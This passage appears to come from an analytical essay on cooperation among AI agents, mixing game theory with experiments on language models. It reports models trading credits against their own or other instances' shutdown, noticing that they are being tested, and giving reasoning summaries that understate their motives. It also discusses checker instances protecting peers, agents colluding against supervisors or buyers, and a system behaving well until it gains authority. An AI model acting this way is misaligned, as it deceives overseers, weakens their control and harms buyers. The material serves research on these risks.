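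Similarity reasoning is also incomplete, because expecting a partner to make the same choice gives an agent no reason to help someone who has no choice to make.

### Credits, upkeep and shutdown

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate such motives in three recent language models. They told each model that it was one of many instances on a platform that charged every instance 10 credits a round for computing costs. Instances earned credits, each worth about a dollar, by completing tasks. They could later spend spare credits on whatever goals they preferred, but the platform permanently shut down any instance whose balance fell below zero.

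The model chose between two packages of work, each of which set the tasks and pay for itself and for another instance. There were four kinds of choice:

- The model could take some credits for itself or let the other instance have 40.
- It could earn the 1 credit it needed to keep running, or let the other have 10,000 and be shut down.
- It could earn 100 credits while the platform shut the other down, or let the other earn the 1 credit it needed.
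- It could keep the tasks it preferred, or give some up so that the other got more of them, for the same pay.

The researchers described the other instance in seven ways. In two of them, the prompt called it the model's own "continuation" or a "fork" of it, and otherwise used nearly the same words for both, saying that the instance had the same weights and context. In another, it had the same weights but a different history. In the rest, it was a different model, and some versions added that this model had similar goals, had similar capabilities, or had mostly used its spare resources to play video games.

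In the baseline condition, the other instance would never learn of the choice. In the public condition, future partners could see it. In the repeated-evaluation condition, the prompt described a simulated evaluation used for training, in which the model's reward was the number of credits it accumulated, averaged over many episodes.

Making choices public should affect a reputation-seeker but not an altruist. Changing "fork" to "continuation" shouldn't affect an agent that helps others only for its own benefit, because a fork and a continuation are equally useful to it. A similarity reasoner should be more willing to give when the evaluation is repeated. In the baseline, the other instance makes no choice that could match the model's own. Over many episodes, though, copies of the model will sometimes choose and sometimes receive, so they all do better if each gives up 20 credits whenever this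 brings another copy 40.

OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol treated its continuation almost as itself. In the baseline, it valued the continuation's credits as highly as its own. It often accepted its own shutdown so that the continuation could have 10,000 credits, and it often let the continuation shut down in return for 100 credits. Its choices seemed to depend only on the pair's total credits. It valued the credits of a fork or of a model with similar goals just as highly, but almost never accepted its own shutdown for either.

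Perrault and Wilder take the difference between "continuation" and "fork" as evidence that Sol has some concern for others, depending on how close they seem to it. But Sol may count a continuation as itself, and so have been acting in its own interest. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

When choices were public, Sol valued other instances' credits more and gave up more of its preferred tasks, which suggests that reputation played a part. However, its shutdown decisions didn't become more cooperative. In the repeated evaluation, Sol became much less generous in nearly every respect and mostly maximised its own immediate credits. It still placed some value on credits for its continuation or a model with similar goals, and gave preferred tasks to its continuation. This pattern is poor evidence of similarity reasoning, which should have made Sol more generous to all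 its copies.

Z.ai's GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. It was somewhat willing to prevent any other instance's shutdown, about equally often in private and in public, which fits a basic concern for others. It also gave more credits and preferred tasks to less similar models when its choices were public, and it cooperated less with everyone in the repeated evaluation.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came closest to the altruist in the table. In the baseline, it valued almost every other instance's credits as highly as its own, let itself be shut down to keep others running, refused to let others shut down, and nearly always took less-preferred tasks for their sake. Making its choices public changed little, although one of these results is based on only five answers because Fable refused 43 of 48 requests.

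The main exception was the model that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. Perrault and Wilder treat this preference as non-instrumental too, because it persisted in all three conditions. But an altruist who cared about what the other instance wanted would have no obvious reason to object to video games, so Fable may care partly about what the credits achieve.

Fable was also the only model that responded to the repeated evaluation by favouring its copies. It valued credits for its continuation or fork more highly than credits for other instances, and became more willing to let copies and models with similar goals shut down for credits. Perrault and Wilder think Fable was trying to maximise the total for the instances that behave most like it. Similarity reasoning would explain this, but a simpler possibility would also explain it: Fable may have read "the model"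 that earns the reward in the prompt as including every copy.

### What the models wrote about their choices

Perrault and Wilder also checked whether the models' written reasoning would have revealed the same motives. They had GPT 5.6 Sol label whether each answer mentioned reputation or reciprocity, or disapproved of how the other instance used its resources. In a sample of 50 answers, they agreed with 90 per cent of its labels.

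For GLM, whose full reasoning was available, most changes in behaviour came from answers that stated the relevant motive. One exception was that GLM treated the video-game player differently when allocating preferred tasks, without clearly giving that as the reason. Only summaries were available for the other two models. Fable's reflected most of the changes, but Sol's understated several and left some out almost entirely, so someone who read only those summaries would underestimate how much Sol responds to being seen.

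The models may also have been reacting to being tested. GLM mentioned that the situation might be artificial in 19 per cent of baseline answers, and Fable in 4 per cent. In the repeated evaluation, where the prompt told the models they were being evaluated, these figures were 46 per cent for GLM and 29 per cent for Fable. Sol mentioned it in only 4 of 400 answers across all conditions. Even when told, the models often didn't mention it, so they probably recognised the test more often than their answers show.

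Perrault and Wilder warn that their results may not predict what the models do elsewhere. Current models don't have very stable dispositions of this kind, and a different framing or suggested role can change their behaviour dramatically. Perrault and Wilder's prompt told models that the choice was up to them, whereas Kundu and colleagues told models to maximise their own points. Perrault and Wilder expect later models to have more lasting dispositions, because developers want agents that can work independently for long periods. Perrault and Wilder offer the experiment mainly as a method for studying those later models.

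### Prediction and training

In security incidents in 2026, some agents gave up chances to succeed at their own tasks in order to help other instances, and the public evidence doesn't settle why. They may have cared about the group, expected the other instances to help them achieve their own goals, or found it easy to coordinate with near copies of themselves.

The motive matters for predicting what such agents will do next. Suppose a company has one instance of a model check another's work, and the checker overlooks mistakes. If the checker hopes for favours in return, the company can stop this by hiding the checker's reports from the other instances. If it cares about those instances for their own sake, hiding the reports won't stop it, and it may go on protecting them even when their goals conflict with its own.

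Developers also need to know the motive to find its source in training. If agents help one another because training rewarded the success of the whole group, rewarding each agent for its own work may make them help less. If they help because they expect copies to choose alike, individual rewards could leave that expectation intact, and pairing each agent with a different model might work better.

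## Do cooperative agents hold up among selfish ones?

A principal may replace a cooperative agent if agents that defect earn more, whatever the agent's reason for cooperating. Developers also tend to keep the versions that score well. Over time, this works like natural selection, so a cooperative agent lasts only if it earns at least as much as the agents that could replace it. Hogg and Jennings's selfless fire-chief agents did badly as selfish ones became more common. Danielson's conditional cooperators and programs such as FairBot limited their losses by defecting on defectors.

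### When like meets like

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) modeled which preferences survive when agents cannot see each other's. Agents from a large population meet in pairs and act on their preferences, and kinds of agent that earn higher payoffs become more common. The moralist's preferences survive. The moralist gives weight $1-\kappa$ to its actual payoff and $\kappa$ to the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. The surviving weight $\kappa$ equals the degree of assortment $r$, the probability that an agent of a very rare kind meets another of its kind.

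If pairs form at random, $r$ is zero. For full siblings who each take their preferences from one parent or the other, it is 1/2. It is 0.3 if graduates learn their business values at school, go into partnership with a former schoolmate 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise pick a partner at random. It would also be 0.3 for a company's software if 30 per cent of its dealings were with its own copies and the rest were with agents drawn at random.

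To see why $\kappa$ must equal $r$, suppose everyone plays $x$ and a few newcomers play $z$. The newcomers meet one another with probability $r$ and established agents otherwise, so they average

$$(1-r)\,u(z, x) + r\,u(z, z).$$

This is the moralist's objective with $\kappa = r$. If the established agents are moralists with that weight, their strategy $x$ already maximises this objective, so newcomers whose strategy scores lower on it earn less than the established agents' $u(x, x)$. If the established agents' strategy doesn't maximise the objective, newcomers with a higher-scoring strategy earn more and can spread.

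In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the arithmetic is the same as for partly similar agents, with $r$ in place of $b$. If agents can't randomise, a few defectors can't spread among cooperators when $\kappa = r$ is at least 1/2, and a few cooperators can't spread among defectors when $r$ is at most 1/3. Between these values, both kinds can coexist. If $r$ stays the same however common each kind is, cooperators make up a share $(3r-1)/(1-r)$ of the population, which is one third when $r = 0.4$.

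Alger and Weibull do let agents randomise, which moves the thresholds to 2/3 and 1/4, as it did for similarity reasoners. With $r = 1/2$, moralists cooperate two thirds of the time and average 2.56. A few agents that always cooperated would average 2.5, and a few that always defected would average 2.33, so neither could spread. Selfish agents persist in this game if $r$ is at most 1/4, because moralists with a weight that low also defect.

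The theorem takes $r$ as given, but agents that can choose their partners may change it. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that with partner choice, agents that play efficiently with their own kind prevail even when preferences are hidden. In a stable outcome, agents pair only with others that carry the same visible label.

### When others can see that an agent will cooperate

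An agent that visibly commits to cooperating can win others' trust, but it also shows defectors who they can exploit. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that can also defect. Everyone sees which agent the other person uses, but not what that person wants. Some people are selfish, and the rest like to cooperate if they think the other person will.

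Suppose these cooperative people value mutual cooperation at 3 units above its usual payoff. Without the restricted agent, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population, so at 40 per cent everyone defects and gets 1. Once the restricted agent is available, 28 per cent of the population adopt it, all of them cooperative. The remaining cooperative people cooperate with the adopters, while selfish people defect against the adopters. Leaving out the extra units, cooperative people now average about 1.3 and selfish people about 2.1.

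Everyone gains at first, but selfish people gain more and so become more common. As the cooperative share falls, fewer people adopt the restricted agent, and when the share reaches one sixth, nobody does. Everyone then defects again, and there are fewer cooperative people than before.

The restricted agent has this weakness because it cooperates with everyone, including known defectors. Ao and Wu show that the pressure can disappear if people may refuse to interact. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the restricted agent and turns away anyone who doesn't, so both groups earn the same. But other equilibria favour selfish people, so the right to refuse removes the pressure only if people use it this way. If people only sometimes see which agent the other uses, adoption ends sooner, and the cooperative share falls less.

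Visible preferences can also reward spite. In an example from Alger, two selfish people fishing in the same lake each put in 4 units of effort and earn 16. A spiteful fisher, who counts half of the other's payoff as a loss, puts in 4.52. A selfish partner who sees this cuts back to 3.87, and the spiteful fisher earns slightly more than 16. So visible preferences favour cooperation only in some games.

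### Four ways to change the game

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for agents that want only their own points. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, a game about trusting someone with an investment, and a game in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The mechanisms were:

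- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round and see the new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** A mediator chooses moves for all agents that delegate to it, following a plan they know in advance.
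- **Contracts.** Agents agree on payments to one another that depend on their moves.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if both agents delegate and defects for an agent that delegates alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, delegating then brings 3 if the other agent delegates, and the same as defecting otherwise. A contract can go further and make cooperating better than defecting whatever the other agent does. If an agent that defects on a cooperator must pay it 3, cooperating always brings 3, while defecting brings 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

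The researchers put the results on a scale where joint defection is 0 per cent and joint cooperation is 100. They also simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps:

| | All models equally common | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not simulated |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | not simulated |
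| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection therefore worked against cooperation, but adding a mechanism reversed this. Some of the improvement probably came from removing models that played badly rather than selfishly. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, for example, often failed to delegate to a mediator when doing so was in their interest. The simulation also can't produce new strategies, and joint defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

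Reputation did badly because the models used it poorly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet, so a good record brought no advantage. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although a shorter future should make a reputation less valuable. Kundu and colleagues rank similarity scores among the three most effective mechanisms in this comparison, but some of the models they tested also trusted random scores.

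### Does reasoning make agents less cooperative?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering often contributed less to a common fund. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and chose between two groups. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven agents were in one group, an agent got back about 0.23 of each token it gave. In one of the groups, members could also spend a token to add 1 to another member's payoff or take away 3.

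Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason in this way, contributed 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, which the researchers defined as giving 5 tokens or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and free-rode 69 per cent of the time. These models are old now and differ in much more than reasoning. The prompts also gave them no goal, so it was unclear whether they should maximise their own tokens.

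A single model, o3-mini, showed the opposite trend. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. With more reasoning, it may have better accounted for the possibility that contributing could earn rewards and avoid punishment. But contributions at high effort varied widely, and the agents' average payoff was lower.

Two explanations of the original finding make different predictions. If reasoning makes a model less cooperative in general, it should reduce cooperation even when cooperating is in the model's interest. If reasoning only helps the model find the dominant move, it should increase defection when there is no mechanism and maintain or increase cooperation when there is one.

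Tewolde and colleagues' two versions of Gemini 3 Flash provide the best comparison, because they are the same model with reasoning on or off. Both almost always defected without a mechanism. On the scale above, the reasoning version averaged 63 per cent with repetition (compared with 65 for the other version), 87 with mediation (85) and 106 with contracts (114). Scores can exceed 100 with contracts because agents pay one another. These are payoffs and not rates of cooperation, but they are no evidence that reasoning made the model generally less cooperative. Nor are they evidence that reasoning helps a model find the dominant move, since this one found it without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that newer models learn to find it without reasoning because developers train them on earlier models' written reasoning.

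The stated goal may matter more than reasoning. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models in a game where six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps all 40 units unless the loss happens, so the group should aim for the target only if the risk of loss is above 50 per cent.

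Four of the models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk, whether or not the target was worth reaching. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which lost them units and helped nobody. The researchers then took a neutrally worded prompt and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 19.9 to 1.4, but Grok 4.20 still contributed 36.7.

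Only GPT-5.6 Luna's contributions then clearly followed the risk, rising from 7.7 units at a risk of 10 per cent to 20.1 at 90 per cent. Claude and Gemini returned to about 20 units at any risk above zero, though a very cautious player might do the same. When the researchers separately asked which plan paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly, but this barely affected how they played. A model can therefore identify the better move without making it, and a model that contributes its share may be doing so out of habit.

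### Mixed groups

Agents that contribute exactly enough to reach a shared target succeed among copies of themselves but can fail when even one other agent contributes less. In experiments by Huynh and colleagues, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups with one of the six replaced by Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units a round until the last round, when it contributed nothing, which left the pool just short.

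Selection could reward contributing less than others. All the players in a group face the same risk, so whoever contributes least has the highest expected payoff in that group, even if the group fails because of it. The researchers simulated populations in which agents tend to copy others that earn more. When the population was a single group of six, Qwen did best. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups formed under this selection reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if a model was picked at random.

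In a population of 30, where agents played in many different groups, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50 and 90 per cent. Qwen still earned more than the others in its own groups, but it made those groups fail more often, which lowered its average across groups. The change came with only seven or eight agents. A company that compares agents across all its teams may therefore favour cooperative agents that it would eliminate if it compared them within each team. The result depended on which models were available and didn't hold when selection was weak.

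*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that tested agents both as the majority in a group and as a minority among unfamiliar partners. The partners included naive altruists, stubborn agents and conditional cooperators, in settings such as haggling and organising a strike. The contestants' agents had some success in negotiation but struggled to persuade others and to enforce norms. The organisers designed the scenarios so that agents could succeed only by finding mutual gains. The contest therefore measured skill at cooperating more than whether cooperators do well against agents that exploit them.

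### How common cooperators have to be

The less an agent can observe about its partners, the more it depends on meeting its own kind. Suppose that some agents use Grim, which cooperates until its partner defects, and the rest always defect. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, a match lasts five rounds on average. An agent that uses Grim can expect 15 points against its own kind and 4 against a defector, and a defector can expect 9 against Grim and 5 against another defector. If a share $g$ of the population uses Grim, it does better than defecting when

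$$15g + 4(1-g) > 9g + 5(1-g),$$

or $g > 1/7$. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, a share of about 6 per cent is enough.

The table compares this with other ways of cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the rest of the population defects:

| Agent | What somebody must observe | When it beats defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | Nothing | It meets its own kind often enough: $r$ above 1/3 when rare, above 1/2 when common |
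| Grim, with an 80% chance of another round | The partner's past moves | More than 1/7 of agents use Grim |
| Constrained maximizer that recognises its own kind 80% of the time and falls victim to defectors 20% of the time | The partner's disposition | More than 1/5 of agents are constrained maximizers |
| Delegates to a mediator that defects for lone delegators | Whether the partner also delegates | Any other agent delegates |

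Each of the last three agents needs information that a defector can't easily fake. A mediator, for example, has to know who has really delegated.

These figures also assume that agents meet in pairs. In a larger group, an agent often can't defect against only one member, so the group may need to exclude defectors or contribute more than the minimum. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which tended to give slightly more than an equal share, could usually still reach the target with one Qwen agent in the group.

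## Whose preferences should an artificial agent consider?

Most artificial agents act for a principal, as when a program bids in an auction on a buyer's behalf. "Best for itself" therefore has to mean best by the principal's preferences. An individually rational agent in this sense represents its principal loyally, and it can still be generous if its principal is. If a charity likes to pay small suppliers early, its purchasing agent pays them early.

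No principal can say in advance what they would want in every situation, so the agent has to fill the gaps. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this to contracts, which are always incomplete. An agent that fills the gaps badly buys its principal the wrong things. If many agents err in the same direction, prices also stop reflecting what people want.

People may also want an agent to choose differently than they would themselves. In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) gave 194 people 20 lottery tickets each to divide with a stranger. Some made their offer directly, and others programmed an agent to make it. Each person played one game in which a rejected offer left both sides with nothing, and another in which the proposer kept her share even if the offer was rejected. Averaged over both games, people offered 7.09 tickets through an agent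 and 6.33 directly. But they offered less when an agent represented the stranger (6.29 tickets) than when they dealt with the stranger in person (7.13).

The researchers suggest that people who program an agent think about their reputation and the long run, while an agent on the other side makes the other person seem more distant. Both differences are smaller than one ticket and barely statistically significant, and the "stranger" was always a computer script. Still, if someone would offer six tickets herself but tells her agent to offer seven, the agent has two standards of hers it could follow.

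### Loyalty and its limits

When both sides in a negotiation have representatives, each representative can concentrate on its own principal, who knows what to expect from it and can hold it to account. A representative that gives weight to the other side's gains may do so without its principal's consent.

The developer would also usually set the weight. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone who uses the models.

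The argument for loyalty is weaker when some of the people affected have no representative. Two companies' agents may agree on night deliveries that suit both companies but wake the whole street. Loyal agents can also harm their own principals. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three competing reservation systems do what their users want by making phantom bookings to be sure of a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people are unable to dine while tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants.

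A designer can protect outsiders by limiting the losses an agent may cause them, by giving those losses weight in its decisions, or both. Suppose an agent maximises its principal's gain but may not cause anyone else a loss greater than 5. It will cause a loss of 4 to gain 1, because losses within the limit count for nothing. An agent with no limit that weights others' losses at $w = 1/2$ won't make that trade, but it will cause a loss of 100 to gain 60. Limits are easier to check and work well against serious harm, while weights cover the many small harms that no rule mentions.

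### Three timetables

Even a designer who wants an agent to consider everyone still has to say how. Suppose an agent schedules a loading dock that a bakery and a florist share. It has three timetables to choose from, and without an agreement both firms get 0:

| Timetable | Bakery | Florist | Sum | Product | Lower payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
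| Split | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| Late | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

An agent that maximises the sum of the bakery's and the florist's payoffs picks the early timetable. The bakery's loyal agent would make the same choice, so an impartial rule can give one side everything it wanted. The loyal agent would choose differently only if it weighted the florist's payoff at more than 1.5 times the bakery's. Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum but does not specify the weights.

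The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the payoffs the two parties fall back on without an agreement, the rule picks the option with the highest value of

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2).$$

With both fallbacks at 0, this rule compares proportional changes. Moving from the early timetable to the split one cuts the bakery's payoff by 30 per cent and triples the florist's. Moving from the split timetable to the late one cuts the bakery's payoff by 43 per cent and raises the florist's by only a third, so the rule selects the split timetable. Gauthier's minimax relative concession also selects it because neither firm gives up more than 30 per cent of what it could have gained.

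The worst-off rule picks the late timetable because its lower payoff is higher than that of any other timetable. The bakery loses 3 units so that the florist can gain its last one. Someone who thinks fairness matters most when people have little may accept that trade-off if the florist is struggling, but it looks odd if the florist is the richer of the two.

The choice of rule matters less if the firms can pay each other. Suppose the payoffs are in thousands of dollars. If the bakery takes the early timetable and pays the florist 2.5, the bakery ends up with 7.5 and the florist with 3.5, and both do better than under the split timetable. A payment of 3.5 leaves them with 6.5 and 4.5, which both prefer to the late timetable. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, so agents may need some form of money or record-keeping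 to make trades like this.

### Scales and false reports

Utilities have no natural unit, so the florist could equally report 10, 30 and 40 instead of 1, 3 and 4. With these figures, the sum rule picks the late timetable (44, against 37 and 20), and the worst-off rule picks the early one, where the lower payoff is 10. Each rule now picks the timetable the other picked before. The product rule still picks the split timetable, because multiplying one party's figures by ten multiplies every product by ten.

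This is an advantage when two companies' agents have no common measure of benefit, but the product favours whoever has the better alternative. If the bakery could get 6 by using another dock, it would reject the late timetable, and the other two timetables would have products of 4 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 3 = 3. The agent would then pick the early timetable and leave the florist with 1.

Each rule also rewards a different lie. Under the sum, a party gains by exaggerating how much it cares. Under the worst-off rule, it gains by pleading poverty: if the bakery divides its figures by ten, it gets the early timetable. Under the product, it gains by overstating its fallback. Suppose the bakery can falsely claim a fallback of 8 and the florist a fallback of 2. Their true payoffs are then:

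| | Florist is honest | Florist claims 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bakery is honest | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Bakery claims 8 | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each firm gains by lying if the other is honest. If both lie, no timetable meets both claims and they get nothing. A fair rule for combining preferences has thus created a game of Chicken.

Principals can get the same effect without lying by building an agent that actually refuses anything below 8. Hadfield and Koh trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who saw that people can gain by sending a representative less eager for a deal than they are. A developer can choose an artificial agent's preferences much more freely than anyone can change a human negotiator's. Hadfield and Koh warn that principals who compete in this way may destroy the gains they are bargaining over. Rules of encounter that make honesty the best strategy, such as the second-price auction, prevent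 this in some settings.

### Do other AI agents count?

The florist might send an agent with preferences of its own. If the agent wanted what the florist wanted and the scheduler counted both, the florist's preferences would count twice. With nine such agents, the payoffs in the florist's column would count ten times, and the late timetable would again have the highest total. A company could gain influence by running more copies of its agent. In ordinary commercial dealings, this is a strong reason to count agents' preferences only through their principals.

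Claude Fable 5.1 was generous with its own credits in Perrault and Wilder's experiment. If it were as generous with its principal's money in a negotiation, it would cost the principal a lot.

The argument about copies doesn't settle what to do if an AI system has interests that matter morally. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) think future systems may have such interests and that developers should prepare now. They propose gradually including AI systems' own preferences in the training rewards and negotiating with the systems over their guiding principles.

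An AI system's own preferences are hard to identify, and Hadfield and Koh note that recent work has challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences. A developer could also train a model to want whatever benefits the developer, then ask everyone else to respect the model's wishes. Defenders of AI interests can reply that children's interests count even though parents shape what their children want. A cautious designer could protect a system from treatment that might harm it and still give its wishes no weight in a dispute over a shared resource, such as a loading dock.

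### Cooperation that harms outsiders

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation looks like the good outcome because the payoff matrix includes everyone affected. The matrix for a pricing game usually leaves out the buyers. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of $2 per unit, and buyers take $10 - p$ units at price $p$. If the sellers compete the price down to $2, buyers take 8 units and gain $32 in total, while the sellers make no profit. If both sellers hold the price at $6, buyers take only 4 units. The sellers then share a profit of $16, but the buyers' gain falls by $24, to $8.

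Either seller could take the whole market by charging slightly less than $6, so keeping the price up means cooperating in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma. Common rationality, team reasoning, concern for the other seller and programs that read each other's code can all help the sellers cooperate. Agents may also cooperate with each other against the people who supervise them.

Pricing algorithms can keep prices high without any of these procedures. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent learning algorithms reached prices above the competitive level in repeated games, and cite evidence of the same effect in Germany's retail petrol market after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One proposed explanation is that the algorithms learn badly because they explore too little. An algorithm that rarely tries a lower price may never learn that undercutting is profitable, and forcing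 algorithms to explore more pushes prices back towards the competitive level.

The seller of the software may prefer that its agents collude. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a supplier could arrange this indirectly by selling competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices up together. Each firm would have bought a loyal agent without making any agreement with its rivals.

An agent that gave buyers the same weight as its owner would charge $2 and earn nothing, so few sellers would install it. It is more practical to have agents compete on behalf of their principals under laws against collusion. Trivedi and colleagues allow for this because they use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria, which can include competition between individuals.

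### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on October 29, 2026, with five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the developers' limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

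This is close to a loyal representative with firm limits and some consideration for others. But considering the florist's circumstances doesn't tell a model which timetable to choose. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that users can now explicitly override the principle about controlling side effects, which previously had the highest level of authority, though the change may make little practical difference. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI, in cutting its style guidance, removed a section asking models to love humanity.

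The new Spec also addresses principals who might want something different on reflection. A model may warn a user that he could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if he had already decided not to send it. By this standard, an agent could tell de Melo's participants that they might prefer a fairer offer, but should then send the offer they choose.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It covers how Claude should help its principals (Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users) and how to weigh helpfulness against other values. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and notes in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that the constitution does not explicitly discuss functional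 decision theory, which would bear on how Claude should treat copies of itself.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) places it among calls for AI that remains under human control. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training. A rule like this limits what an agent may do for its principal, but it doesn't help the agent divide a benefit between two firms that both follow the rules.

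### Training agents for a world with other agents

Trivedi and colleagues argue that a better statement of what people want won't be enough, because developers mostly train AI systems as if each were alone. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ doesn't depend on the system's policy $\pi$, its general way of acting. Once the system is in use, people and other programs notice how it behaves and adapt. The probabilities then depend on the policy, written $P_\pi(s' \mid s, a)$, so the system faces conditions it didn't train in. The more aggressively it exploits a pattern, such as restaurants honouring every booking, the sooner others change it.

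They conclude that an extremely capable system trained in this way is unlikely to be cooperative, and recommend testing systems against partners that adapt. Their argument is a good explanation of why good performance alone doesn't predict good results in a group. It is less convincing as a forecast, because a capable system might learn how people react to one another from the record of human history. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested also made good use of mediators and contracts, although those games had clearly stated rules, which real markets often lack.

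Buyers will influence which agents survive. Hadfield and Koh observe that an agent's value to a buyer depends on which agents other people have bought. One type may work best with its own kind, which favours whichever type is already common, while another may be valuable because it exploits that type. They also describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish ordinary machines from ones that multiply faster, the faster ones take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model is simple, but it shows that a market of willing buyers doesn't necessarily select agents that serve people.

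Mossakowski and Grass want humans and advanced AI systems to support each other's aims instead. They describe this as a Berge equilibrium, which requires

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and all moves } s_{-i} \text{ by the others.}$$

A Berge equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent's payoff would rise if the other agents changed their strategies. This differs from a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its own payoff by changing only its own strategy. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one Berge equilibrium, in which both players cooperate.

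With two agents, mutual support is the same as each agent caring only about the other, so it has the same faults. The agents do each other favours that harm the giver more than they help the receiver, and in Hi-Lo, both High-High and Low-Low are Berge equilibria. The agents therefore also need to give some weight to their own losses, and they need a way to choose between equilibria.

Mossakowski and Grass prefer considering an AI system's aims to having it serve people one-sidedly. They think a system whose aims nobody considers will have no robust reason to keep cooperating once it is more capable than people. This argument assumes that the system's aims conflict with ours. A system that cared about people for their own sake wouldn't need anything in return, but they doubt that anyone could verify that a system cared in this way.

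Mossakowski and Grass also acknowledge that current AI development meets none of the conditions for a Berge equilibrium. Each side would have to know what the other wants, but even developers can't read an AI system's objectives. Each would have to believe that the other was trying to help it, but AI systems have no reason to believe this of people. Each would also have to detect when the other stopped cooperating and respond, but AI systems have no means of dealing with people who break agreements. Mossakowski and Grass propose starting with strong guidance and handing over authority step by step as a system proves cooperative. But developers who can't read a system's objectives would have to judge it by its behaviour, and an uncooperative system that wanted more authority would also have reason to behave well until it got it.
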